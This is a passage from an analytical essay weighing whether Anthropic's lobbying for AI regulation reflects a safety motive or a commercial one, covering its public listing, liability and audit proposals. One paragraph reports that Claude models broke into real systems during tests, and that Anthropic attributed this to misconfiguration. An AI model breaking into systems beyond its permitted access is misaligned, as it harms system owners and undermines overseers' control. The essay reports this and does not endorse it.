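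Calvin also listed actions that suggest a commercial motive. Anthropic was designing its own chips, spending heavily to accelerate AI research, and letting Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks. It had also dropped a promise to slow or stop by itself if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied that the first three were ordinary business from before his call for a slowdown, and that the company needed flexibility in its safety policy. Both answers are plausible, but a company that put profit first would give them too. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next generation of models is stronger evidence of a safety motive, because competitors were free to keep going.

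The exemptions for small firms count against the charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but they are weaker evidence against a commercial motive in general. Startups have allies in Congress, so exempting them makes a bill easier to pass. Most startups also pose little threat to Anthropic, which could protect its position just as well by burdening the few labs close behind it.

The best evidence for self-interest in Anthropic's private lobbying is the leaked draft, with its weak enforcement, and a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. According to Calvin, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and said the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals," but later walked this back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled both matters better.

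The letter fits poorly with Sacks's claim, though. A company that wanted to frighten Congress into regulating would have emphasized a break-in by its own model, but Anthropic played it down. So8res describes a similar response in a September television interview. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei if he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high." Both episodes look like attempts to protect the company's reputation, which is a commercial motive, but one that would give Anthropic a reason to calm fears about AI rather than stoke them.

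Anthropic filed for a public listing in October, between Amodei's two essays. A company mainly concerned with its share price would not normally ask for the government to have power to stop its products at such a time. Some critics reply that the warnings are advertising, because an AI dangerous enough to destroy humanity must be good enough to do office work. That could explain the frightening language, but it explains much less well why Amodei wanted delays and insisted that companies remain liable for harm even when they obey the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with him about liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

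Karpf draws the opposite conclusion from the listing, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone it. Altman did postpone OpenAI's, citing "everything happening with safety." The contrast is embarrassing for Anthropic but not conclusive, because OpenAI may have had financial reasons to wait. Going public is equally consistent with Amodei's theory that a safety-minded company needs to stay in front and with a wish to get rich. Anthropic will be easier to judge when public shareholders want faster growth and a safety measure would prevent it.

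### Can a self-interested company propose a good rule?

Suppose Congress is considering an audit that would cost each large lab $20 million a year and catch one dangerous model in a decade. Its cost and benefit would be the same whether its sponsor wanted to protect the public or bankrupt a competitor. Rejecting the audit because Anthropic might profit would leave the public exposed to the dangerous model. But legislators who accepted it because Amodei was sincere might overlook a cheaper audit that worked just as well and did less harm to smaller labs.

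Motives still matter when legislators have to take the company's word for something. Anthropic knows far more than Congress about what its unreleased models can do and what an audit would cost. If Anthropic has an interest in how those questions are answered, Congress should also ask outside researchers about the danger and small developers about the cost. Motives also matter when a law leaves room for interpretation, because a company that lobbied for the law may later lobby the agency that applies it.

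Congress has options besides adopting Anthropic's proposals or doing nothing. Wimbish and Dayen would start with existing laws, and Karpf cites Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce its rules more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm. Kahn thinks a safety law could leave plenty of competition. Amodei wants both liability and new rules because he doubts that the threat of a lawsuit is enough to prevent a catastrophe. The disagreement is over whether companies would take enough care if they only had to pay for the damage afterward. Whatever Amodei's motives, a company might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, and its victims might not be alive to sue.
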